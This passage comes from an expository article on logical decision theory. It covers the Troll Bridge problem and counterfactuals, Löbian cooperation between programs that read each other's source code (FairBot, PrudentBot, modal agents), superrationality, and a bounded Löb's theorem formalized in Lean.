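3. It follows that PA also proves that crossing leads to 10, since anything follows from supposing that the agent crosses. PA can confirm that it has such a proof, and that the agent crosses when there is one. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
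4. PA has now contradicted itself, so the troll blows up the bridge and crossing does lead to −10.
5. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

The agent finds no proof that crossing gives a better payoff, so it does not cross. In the depth table, it crosses only at depth 0, the only depth at which □⊥ is true.

The argument depends on details of the agent's code. If modal UDT considers staying off the bridge first, it stays off at depth 0, crosses at every greater depth and gets 10. Demski answers a similar objection by adapting the troll to the agent, since what counts as a bad reason depends on the agent. For instance, the troll could blow up the bridge if PA proves that the agent won't cross. This is Fallenstein's problem in another form, and modal UDT then stays off the bridge regardless of which action it considers first.

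Demski objects that the agent is certain crossing would end in disaster, when it should be uncertain. It reasons as if crossing could make PA inconsistent. Demski doesn't object to the choice not to cross, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that PA is consistent, and so can't prove that the bridge is safe.

A version with probabilities makes the choice look worse. The agent gives probability 0 to anything its logic refutes, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected payoff. Its chicken rule makes it cross if it gives crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, this again yields a proof that crossing leads to −10. Because the agent is certain of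 the outcome, it never weighs the risk, and it would refuse to cross even if the payoff were −0.000001 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing.

Experience may not help either. Demski reports that an agent using logical induction, a method for learning probabilities of mathematical statements, could cross safely for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

Several commenters on *Troll Bridge* defend the agent. One retells its reasoning in a way that sounds sane: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, so I have proved that my logic is consistent, so it is inconsistent, and the bridge will blow up. Another argues that the agent is right about what kind of agent it is, and that an observer who knew its code and saw it start to cross should expect an explosion. A third agrees about the observer, but thinks an agent making a choice should consider only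 what its action would cause.

In reply, Demski compared the agent to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would bungle the checkmate, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. Demski later conceded that it can make sense to expect further mistakes after a move that already looks foolish, though not if the move looks foolish only because one expects those mistakes. Demski was willing to consider that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sanely, but still thought the agent with probabilities was plainly wrong.

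The dispute is about whether an agent may treat its action as evidence about its own logic. Demski compares this to evidential decision theory, which also evaluates an action by adding it to what the agent knows. Nobody disputes the defenders' argument that the inference is valid. But the agent needs to know what it would gain by acting, whereas an observer needs to explain an action that has already happened. The version with probabilities suggests that the inference is unreliable for the agent's purpose, since it gives the same answer however small the danger is.

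Agents need the chicken rule, or something similar, to avoid the spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem, but the troll in Troll Bridge exploits it. Demski concludes that dropping the rule would be worse than keeping it, because ordinary spurious proofs are much more common.

### Other ways to define counterfactuals

An alternative is to intervene on the action, as causal decision theory does. In the models Sjölander uses, an equation determines each variable from its causes. To see what would happen if the agent acted differently, one deletes the equation for the action and puts the chosen value into the other equations. Anything that isn't an effect of the action stays the same. In Troll Bridge, this includes the consistency of PA, so crossing brings 10.

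Eisenstat recommends something like this in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. The argument against crossing infers from the action that the agent's proof search succeeded. This reasons backward from effect to cause, because the search causes the action, and an intervention would cut that link. Eisenstat adds that nobody has a good equivalent of intervention for logic. Intervening on the agent's physical act brings back two-boxing, and intervening on its algorithm has the same difficulty as the graph version of UDT. Soares and Fallenstein point out that even a causal model is hard to specify for an agent made of transistors, because there may be no single component that counts as "the action".

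Another idea is to judge conditionals by the length of their proofs. Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if "if φ, then ψ" has a much shorter proof than "if φ, then not ψ", then ψ is what would happen if φ were true. This handles the simple five-and-ten problem, where the correct conditional has a short proof. Eisenstat refuted the conjecture with a counterexample on which Demski based Troll Bridge. In the counterexample, action 2 yields 5, and action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that it leads to 10. PA proves that action 1 leads to 0 and doesn't prove that it leads to 10, although 10 seems the right answer. If the length of the agent's search is limited, PA proves both statements, but the proof of the wrong one is far shorter.

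*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to save the conjecture by measuring the distance between statements differently, but Eisenstat found a counterexample to that version too. *Counterfactual Induction* uses a variant of logical induction to give well-defined answers about impossible situations, based on proof length. Those answers may not be sensible, however, and Demski notes that Troll Bridge was originally aimed at proof-length counterfactuals. Slepnev had also warned that someone could rig a formal system to make particular proofs longer.

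Making the agent uncertain about its own action avoids dividing by zero, but its expectations can still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be malfunctioning if it did so. If it always goes left for this reason, its mistake is much like the one in Troll Bridge. Forcing the agent to try each action at random gives it experience of the alternatives, but the troll in Troll Bridge can punish random crossings too.

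Demski's *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) suggests treating counterfactual expectations like subjective probabilities, which need only satisfy some basic rules. One such rule is that if the agent takes an action, what it expected from that action should happen. These expectations don't have to follow every proof, so an agent could prove that crossing leads to −10, still expect 10 from crossing, and cross. This blocks the Löbian argument, which assumes that such a proof would stop the agent.

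Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its ordinary conditional ones, someone can sell it a set of bets certain to lose money. The proposed solution is to make the two agree in situations that actually arise, but let them differ inside a hypothetical. In Troll Bridge, the agent expects 10 from crossing on both measures. Under the supposition that PA proves that crossing is disastrous, only the conditional expectation falls, so the agent would still cross. The argument therefore never yields the proof, and the two expectations never actually diverge.

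In the comments on Troll Bridge, a reader worried about an agent that would ignore a proof that its expectations were wrong. Demski accepted this as the sacrifice needed to solve the problem, and argued that an agent should learn its counterfactuals from experience, such as by crossing similar bridges, rather than deduce them. This approach still needs rules that would bring the learned and deduced expectations together as the agent learns, without forcing it to follow every proof, and Demski hadn't constructed them.

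Soares and Fallenstein are less sure that a general solution exists. People seem able to reason sensibly about some impossibilities. They can describe how internet security would fail if P equaled NP (that is, if every problem whose solutions are easy to check were also easy to solve), and the description would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ. Formal logic doesn't separate sensible conclusions from absurd ones in such cases, because everything follows from a falsehood. If an algorithm returned a different output than it does, some law of logic would have to fail, and Soares and Fallenstein doubt that asking which one is even meaningful.

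## Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that read each other

Modal UDT cooperates with an exact copy of itself because PA proves that the two moves are the same. Players with different programs have no such guarantee, but if each program can read the other's source code, it can look for a proof of what the other will do. This avoids some problems with counterfactuals, since the proof is about the opponent's actual move rather than an action the agent may never take.

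### A game of submitting programs

Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, imagined a tournament between computer programs. Each program receives its opponent's program as data, and each pair meets once. As before, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Howard's own entry cooperates if the opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee had found the same solution in an unpublished 1984 paper, and Barasz and colleagues call such a program *CliqueBot*. A CliqueBot gets its own text by quining. In a tournament with five CliqueBots and five programs that always defect, each CliqueBot gets 2 from each of the other four CliqueBots and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Each defector gets 1 from each of its nine opponents, for a total of 9.

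Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gave the general definition. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could get more by submitting a different program while the other's program stays the same. Two CliqueBots meet this condition because a player who submits any other text faces a CliqueBot that defects, and so gets at most 1 instead of 2.

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the ordinary one-shot game, but the game of submitting programs has many. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, point out that two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, whether or not they randomize, as long as each player gets at least its "threat point".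 A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the other players can hold it to, which is 1 in this game. Readable code therefore makes cooperation stable, but it doesn't explain why the players would settle on cooperation over another equilibrium.

CliqueBot is also brittle. Howard noted that adding a few spaces to one line produces a new type of program, which cooperates with its own copies and defects against the original. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) observe in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard's program, written in BASIC, and McAfee's, a formula of recursion theory, would have defected against each other.

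Howard suggested comparing only the subroutines that play the Prisoner's Dilemma, but those would still have to match exactly. A list of acceptable opponents would allow more variety, but the designers would have to anticipate one another's programs. Two programs that run each other's code fall into the regress described earlier, unless each cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise runs its opponent. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that run their opponents. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act the same. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead.

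### FairBot and the Löbian circle

*FairBot* cooperates with an opponent exactly if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. Let X(Y) mean that X cooperates with Y, and write FB for FairBot. Then, for every opponent X:

FB(X) ↔ □X(FB)

Suppose that two people write FairBots independently, in different programming languages. Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B that the second cooperates with the first. Each move depends on a proof about the other, so it isn't obvious that either search succeeds. Barasz and colleagues call this a "Löbian circle", and PA can resolve it as follows:

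1. □B → A and □A → B. These follow from the code of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining the two parts of line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), since a proof of both statements provides a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 3 and 2.
5. A ∧ B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

PA proves that both programs cooperate, so both searches succeed and each player gets 2. The argument doesn't assume that the programs have the same text or even that they make the same move. Slepnev had already proved in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates with itself.

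Lines 1 to 5 prove that both FairBots cooperate, which rules out mutual defection. Mutual defection looks just as consistent because, if both programs defect, PA can't prove that either cooperates, so both searches fail and both programs defect, as their code requires. But this reasoning assumes that no proof of cooperation exists. In the depth table, every boxed formula is true at depth 0, so both programs cooperate there. At each later depth, both have cooperated at all smaller depths, so they cooperate again.

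The result depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate. Two programs that each defect exactly if PA proves that the other defects will both defect and get only 1 each, even though they cooperate by default. The same five lines show this, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

FairBots can cooperate even if they use different axioms, as long as each one's system proves everything that PA proves. Barasz and colleagues describe one FairBot that uses PA with the false axiom □⊥ and another that uses PA+1. The two systems contradict each other, but each contains the PA proof that both programs cooperate. The false axiom makes the first FairBot vulnerable to other opponents, because it would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if PA is inconsistent, and that program would defect.

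An agent is *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. The ordinary FairBot is unexploitable because it cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent will, and PA proves only truths. Two FairBots therefore form a program equilibrium. A player who replaces FairBot with a program that defects gets 1, and replacing it with one that cooperates yields at most 2. Versions that search only proofs up to a large enough length also cooperate with each other. Duclaux and colleagues have checked results of this kind by computer.

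### PrudentBot

*CooperateBot* (CB) always cooperates, and PA can easily prove it, so FairBot cooperates too and gets 2. It could have had 3 by defecting, because CooperateBot would have cooperated anyway. *PrudentBot* (PB) collects the extra point. It cooperates with an opponent if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against *DefectBot* (DB), the program that always defects.

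As a formula:

PB(X) ↔ □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB))

The first condition makes PrudentBot unexploitable for the same reason that FairBot is. The second checks whether the opponent defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails this check because it always cooperates.

The second check needs PA+1 because FairBot defects against DefectBot only after failing to find a proof. PA cannot prove that this search fails, because FB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥, but PA+1 can. The same is true of any search for a proof of something that PA refutes. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against FairBot and against its own copy. A system stronger than PA+1 would let PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents at no risk, since the first check already protects it.

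PrudentBot's results against four opponents are as follows, with its own payoff first:

| Opponent | PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot | PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot | PrudentBot's move | Opponent's move | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | yes | yes | C | C | 2, 2 |
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | C | C | 2, 2 |
| CooperateBot | yes | no | D | C | 3, 0 |
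| DefectBot | no | yes | D | D | 1, 1 |

PrudentBot's second check succeeds against FairBot, so PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB). FairBot's rule is FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB). These two formulas form another Löbian circle, so both programs cooperate.

When PrudentBot plays against itself, the second check is whether PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA proves that DefectBot cooperates, so PB(DB) is equivalent to □⊥. PA+1 proves that □⊥ is false and therefore that PrudentBot defects, so the check passes. The equation for PrudentBot's move against itself then reduces to p ↔ □p, whose only solution is that it cooperates.

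Against CooperateBot, PrudentBot's second check passes only if PA+1 proves something false. PB(CB) is equivalent to □□⊥, the statement that PA+1 is inconsistent. Since PA+1 is consistent, PrudentBot defects, although proving this requires PA+2.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a larger class. A *modal agent* X decides whether to cooperate with an opponent Z by a fixed formula φ about what Z does:

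X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ))

Here Y₁ to Yₙ are simpler modal agents that serve as test opponents, as DefectBot does for PrudentBot. Every statement about Z's moves must be inside a box. An agent that uses no test opponents has rank 0, and any other modal agent has a higher rank than each of its test opponents. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0, and PrudentBot has rank 1.

Every match between two modal agents has exactly one outcome, which depends only on the agents' formulas. In the simplest case, both agents have rank 0, and their moves x and y satisfy x ↔ φ(y) and y ↔ ψ(x), where φ and ψ are their formulas. Substituting the second equation into the first gives x ↔ φ(ψ(x)). Here x occurs only inside boxes, so the fixed-point theorem gives a unique solution. For agents of higher rank, one first solves their matches against the test opponents, a process that ends because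 the ranks keep falling.

Barasz and colleagues also prove that a modal agent makes the same move against any two opponents that provably behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot isn't a modal agent, because it cooperates with exact copies of itself but not with equivalent programs written differently.

PrudentBot needs a test opponent because no modal agent of rank 0 can both achieve mutual cooperation with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. Suppose that X has rank 0 and that X and FairBot cooperate with each other. Since FairBot cooperates, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. PA also proves that this proof exists, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with X. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X too. X's formula uses no other information about its opponent, so X must make the same move against both, which means it cooperates with CooperateBot.

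### No best modal agent

No program does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program there can be an opponent that cooperates with everyone else but not with it. Barasz and colleagues describe three obstacles to optimal play that arise even among modal agents, which can't single out a program by its text.

If two modal agents behave differently against some modal agent, there is a third modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second, so an agent can get a lower payoff in one match because of what it would do in another. For example, *TrollBot* cooperates with an opponent if and only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot, gets only 1.

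A second obstacle is that an agent may be safe from exploitation by modal agents but not by other programs. *JustBot* cooperates with an opponent exactly if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot follows the same rule, except that it refers to its own source code where JustBot refers to FairBot's. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents can't distinguish it from FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code can exploit JustBot, because JustBot cooperates with it while it defects.

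The third obstacle is that a modal agent has only a fixed number of boxes, so some opponents cooperate too late for it. Version K of *WaitFairBot* defects at every depth up to K and cooperates later only if a stronger system than PA proves that its opponent cooperates. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot if K is large enough. By the time WaitFairBot could cooperate, the other agent has settled on defecting, as it would against DefectBot.

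These obstacles don't rule out every standard of optimality. Barasz and colleagues suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough against opponents one would expect to meet, since nobody should expect a TrollBot to arise naturally. They haven't found a way to make this argument precise.

### Choosing a program and choosing an act

In program equilibrium, each player chooses which program to submit before either program moves, whereas the dispute about the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy is about which act is rational. A commenter on Slepnev's draft *Loebian cooperation version 2* recommended stating this difference at the start, because readers could easily confuse choosing which program to submit with choosing what a program should output.

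A causal decision theorist can consistently submit FairBot, because the opponent's program will read the submitted text and the choice of program therefore has a causal effect on the opponent's move. Defection also no longer dominates, since against a player who submits FairBot, DefectBot earns 1 and FairBot earns 2. This does not show that a player should cooperate when the opponent's move is already fixed. In 1987, Ken Binmore discussed players who exchange their Gödel numbers and still regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

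In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn raises a related problem for players who merely form visible intentions. If a player gains by ignoring an intention, the opponent has no reason to expect the player to carry it out. The problem disappears if the conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines the player. FairBot can't secure its opponent's cooperation and then decide to defect, because its code contains no such step. The result depends on the program being binding, since a human player who could override FairBot at the last moment would get 3 instead of 2 by defecting.

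Updateless decision theory is meant to close this gap by also accounting for how the agent's algorithm affects an opponent that analyzes it. But FairBot cooperates if and only if PA proves that the agent cooperates, so the match has the same formulas as Newcomb's problem with the predictor that looks for proofs, and modal UDT fails in the same way. FairBot defects no matter which action modal UDT considers first, so modal UDT gets at most 1, while CooperateBot gets 2 without any reasoning.

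A designer who knows the opponent is FairBot can thus submit a program that gets a payoff of 2, while an agent that chooses its action using modal UDT gets less. The theorems about FairBot show which programs are worth submitting, but they don't provide a decision theory that would lead an agent to act like those programs.

### Is it right to defect against CooperateBot?

Barasz and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to question whether FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a virtue. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out and infect other people. The virus could mutate into a form that would put its host in hospital, with a small chance of causing a full outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating. The person would cooperate by going out and infecting their friends,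 but nobody would feel obliged to do that in return.

The example works partly because a virus has no interests that most people care about. Many people would hesitate to take advantage of a person who always cooperates, because they care about that person's interests. Barasz and colleagues answer that such concern would change the payoffs, so the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This is a fair reply if the payoffs include everything the player cares about, as game theorists usually assume. Defecting against CooperateBot then brings 3 instead of 2, because CooperateBot cooperates with every opponent.

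Philosophers had already disagreed about this case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn contrasts David Gauthier's "constrained maximization" with Peter Danielson's "reciprocal cooperation". A constrained maximizer cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. A reciprocal cooperator also requires that the other player would respond to defection by defecting. Danielson wrote programs that approximate both rules. The programs do equally well against themselves, each other and unconditional defectors, but only the reciprocal cooperator gets the highest payoff against an unconditional cooperator. The two rules differ in much the same way as FairBot and PrudentBot.

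Defecting against CooperateBot can still lower an agent's payoff in other matches if other players' behavior depends on how the agent treats CooperateBot. Suppose an opponent cooperates if and only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot passes this test and gets 2, while PrudentBot fails it and gets 1. So PrudentBot does better than FairBot against CooperateBot itself, but which policy is better overall depends on the other players.

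### Superrationality

The idea that rational players would cooperate because they reason alike predates these programs. Anatol Rapoport proposed it in the 1960s, and Douglas Hofstadter later named it "superrationality". *Sanity and Survival* (Hofstadter, 1985) compares the players to two children in different counties who divide 507 by 13. Both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reason alone determines the right move in a symmetric game, all rational players will make the same move, so they should compare a world in which everyone cooperates with one in which everyone defects.

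Hofstadter tried this on twenty friends. Each chose one move to play against all nineteen others. A match paid each player $3 if both cooperated and $1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen defected and got $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each. Even among the cooperators, most of the explanations Hofstadter reports were not the one he wanted. One person flipped a coin, and another didn't want a journal to name him as a defector.

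In Hofstadter's argument, the players must reason well and also rely on one another to be rational, to rely on everyone else's rationality, and so on. He saw how fragile this reliance can be in another game, in which everyone gets $1,000 if nobody pushes a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100, and a single push leaves those who refrained with nothing. A player who suspects that somebody might waver begins to waver too, then realizes that everyone else is probably doing the same. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt".

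Howard's tournament assumes that players know each other's algorithms, rather than that they know each other to be rational. This requires players to observe more than Hofstadter's friends, who couldn't even communicate, but it assumes less about what the players are like. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate even though they follow different rules and neither assumes that its opponent is rational. Reverberant doubt doesn't arise, because a single proof using Löb's theorem settles the whole chain of expectations.

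Slepnev's draft describes a program closer to Hofstadter's idea. It cooperates if it can prove that it and its opponent will make the same move. The proof is trivial against an exact copy but needs Löb's theorem against a different program of the same kind. The program can't be exploited, because it cooperates only if its opponent provably does the same. But it still has to read the opponent's code to establish the similarity that Hofstadter assumed.

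The results support part of superrationality, because they show that cooperation in a single game can be stable between self-interested players without punishment or an outside enforcer. They don't show that two people who merely believe each other to be rational should cooperate. LaVictoire and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in the one-shot game and answer "no, not yet", mainly because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial.

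Some games have several outcomes that symmetric reasoners could accept, even when the programs can read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like FairBot and PrudentBot then face a coordination or bargaining problem, which their proofs don't resolve. It is even less clear what the programs should try to prove when three players must agree by majority on how to divide a prize.

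## Agents with a limit on proof length

The results on FairBot, PrudentBot and modal UDT assume an agent that always knows whether PA proves a given statement, even when no proof exists and a search for one would never end. Arbital's *Modal combat* gives FairBot a halting oracle. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that without a limit on proof length, FairBot isn't strictly a computer program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof.

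An outside observer can still work out what these agents do by solving their equations in a depth table. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) observe in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that a finite algorithm thus gives the outcomes of games between players that couldn't physically exist. A player could use the same shortcut only if its opponent were given as a modal formula. Against ordinary code, it has to search for proofs and must stop searching at some point.

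### What a budget changes

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) measures proofs in characters rather than lines, because a three-line proof could contain a line too long for any computer to store. The notation □ₖφ means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. A FairBot with limit k searches for a proof of at most k characters that its opponent cooperates. The search always ends, and FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise.

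The limit on proof length can change the result. Critch and colleagues describe a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. With a limit of 10 characters, no proof that DefectBot defects is short enough, so the program cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, it easily finds a proof and defects. A small limit is less dangerous for FairBot, which defects by default. FairBot may miss a chance to cooperate, but no opponent can exploit it.

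The search in Duclaux and colleagues' code tries every string up to the limit, and the number of strings grows exponentially with length. Even with an alphabet of two characters, there are more than 10⁹⁰ strings of length 300. Practical theorem provers search more efficiently, but Duclaux and colleagues still consider the full search impractical. Instead of running the programs, they prove what the programs would do.

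### Löb's theorem with lengths attached

When the limit on proof length is enormous, such as 10¹⁰⁰ characters, two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do in this case, and none of them got it right at first. Most people expect each copy to wait for a proof about the other until it reaches the limit, and then defect.

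Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a budget that a program can compute from k.

**If PA proves, for every k, that p(k) is true whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.**

The proof-length limit f(k) must grow fast enough to allow for two sources of length that don't matter in the original theorem. First, writing k in binary takes about log k digits, so a proof about a particular k must be at least that long. Second, the original proof uses the step □S → □□S, and the proof that S has a proof may be longer than the proof of S. Critch defines E(m) so that if S has a proof of m characters, some proof of at most E(m) characters shows this. Critch's theorem requires f(k) to grow faster than E(c log k) for every constant c. If E(m) is proportional to m, any limit that grows faster than log k is enough.

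The proof follows Löb's, but keeps track of lengths. For each k, choose a length m that grows faster than log k, but slowly enough for f(k) to outgrow E(m). The diagonal lemma supplies a statement S(k) that is equivalent to "if S(k) has a proof of at most m characters, then p(k)". For large k:

1. Suppose that S(k) has a proof of at most m characters.
2. A proof of at most E(m) characters then shows that it does.
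3. Combining these two proofs with the definition of S(k) gives a proof of p(k). Its length is about m + E(m) plus a multiple of log k, which is less than f(k).
4. By the theorem's assumption, p(k) is true.
5. Lines 1 to 4 show that if S(k) has a proof of at most m characters, then p(k) is true. This is what S(k) states, so S(k) is true.
6. The argument so far is a single proof that covers every large k. Applying it to one particular k adds only a multiple of log k characters, so S(k) has a proof of at most m characters.
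7. By line 5, p(k) is true.

The circle closes because the self-referential proof is tiny compared with the budget. The number 10¹⁰⁰, for example, has only 333 binary digits.

Let p(k) be the statement that FairBot with budget k cooperates with its copy, and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both copies find it and cooperate. PA can prove this implication from the code, so the theorem implies that both copies cooperate whenever k is above the threshold.

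Critch extends the result to programs with different source code and different budgets. Each agent must cooperate if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and its budget must include an allowance that grows with the length of the opponent's code. Any two such agents cooperate once both budgets are large enough. Independently written FairBots can therefore cooperate without infinite resources.

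The theorem doesn't give the threshold. Critch assumed that a suitable function E exists and expected it to be roughly proportional to m in practical proof systems. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for one proof system. This is enough for the theorem, because (log k)¹⁶ eventually falls below k, but with logarithms to base 2 that happens only when k is above 10³². The real threshold may be far lower, but this bound doesn't guarantee the theorem's result for any budget that could be used in practice.

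### DupocBot against CupodBot

Duclaux and colleagues call the FairBot with a budget *DupocBot*, for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". *CupodBot*, for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", is the program that cooperated with DefectBot when its budget was 10 characters. Critch and colleagues had introduced both programs and left the outcome of a match between them as an open problem.

Without budgets, the depth table settles the match in two rows. Let a mean that DupocBot cooperates, and b that CupodBot does:

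a ↔ □b
b ↔ ¬□¬a

At depth 0 every box is true, so DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every later depth both boxes are false, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This calculation doesn't directly apply to programs with a limit on proof length. These programs compute their moves in finitely many steps, so PA can prove what both of them do, and the outcome depends on whether a proof fits within the limit.

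Duclaux and colleagues solve the problem by exchanging C and D. Their proof system, S, is PA with two extra symbols for the actions and an extra axiom that makes one action 0 and the other 1 without specifying which. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof, and it has the same length because length is the number of symbols. Program names are constructed so that the exchange also turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's and vice versa.

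DupocBot looks for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. The exchange turns such a proof into a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, which is what CupodBot looks for. With equal budgets, the two searches therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect, so both proved statements would be false. Since S proves only true statements, both searches fail and each program takes its default action. The result is (D, C), with a payoff of 3 for DupocBot and 0 for CupodBot.

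This holds at every budget. But the theorem is about S, whereas Critch and colleagues posed the problem for an unspecified extension of PA. In a system that treats the two actions differently, a proof and its mirror image could have different lengths, and only one might fit in the budget.

### Proving that a search fails

An agent sometimes needs to prove that another agent's search will find nothing. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that such a proof can be long. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

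If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and S would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is then true but has no proof of at most k symbols. It does have a longer proof, which can check every string that AntiBot tried. So proving that a search has failed can take more symbols than the search's limit allows.

Nobody knows in general how many more symbols it takes. The question is connected to consistency, as it was for agents without a budget. If S could derive a contradiction in slightly fewer than k symbols, it could also prove any short statement within k symbols, so a search for a proof of that statement would succeed. A proof that the search fails therefore amounts to a proof that S cannot derive a contradiction in fewer than about k symbols.

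For each number n, S can prove that none of its proofs of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction, because this is a finite check. Harvey Friedman (in unpublished work from 1979) and Pavel Pudlák (in 1986) showed that proving this takes at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero. Duclaux and colleagues treat it as an open question whether about n symbols are enough.

The outcome of some matches depends on whether a proof fits within the length limit. *CupodTrollBot* cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is exactly CupodBot's. Against DupocBot it finds no such proof, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and both programs have the same limit. Both cooperate if that proof fits within the limit; otherwise DupocBot defects.

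PrudentBot has the same difficulty, because it has to prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues use PA+1 for this second check, but the bounded version in Duclaux and colleagues' paper uses S with budget k for both checks. Its results, for large budgets and with PrudentBot's move first, are:

| Opponent | No budget | Budget k, if the failure proof doesn't fit | Budget k, if it fits |
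|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| DupocBot (FairBot) | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |

It is therefore unknown whether this bounded version still cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself. A designer could probably avoid the problem by letting the second search also use the axiom that S is consistent, as the original PrudentBot does. A short proof would then show that DupocBot, whatever its budget, fails to find a proof of a false statement.

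Results that rely only on the soundness of the proof system are more likely to survive a limit on proof length. DupocBot is unexploitable at every budget, since any proof it finds is correct. Modal UDT still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem if each of its checks has a large enough budget. Soundness alone guarantees that the first two checks fail, so no proof of their failure is needed, and the third check needs only a short proof to succeed.

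Critch suggested in 2016 that every theorem of provability logic may have a bounded counterpart. But in 2022 Critch and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether existing logic could establish bounded versions of all the modal agents. PrudentBot is one reason for the doubt.

### Checking the theory by computer

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong. Critch and colleagues define DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They state that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that it defects against every opponent when the limit on proof length is large enough. If DIMCID found a proof of the conditional, it would defect, and the conditional would be true because DIMCID had not cooperated. By the bounded Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. This proof is spurious, like the one that makes an agent take $5 instead of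 $10.

To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. The result has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions and statements, and AI agents wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean checks the agents' proofs, but a reader still has to check that ten basic definitions mean what they should. About 96,000 of the lines prove the degree-16 bound that the bounded Löb's theorem needs.

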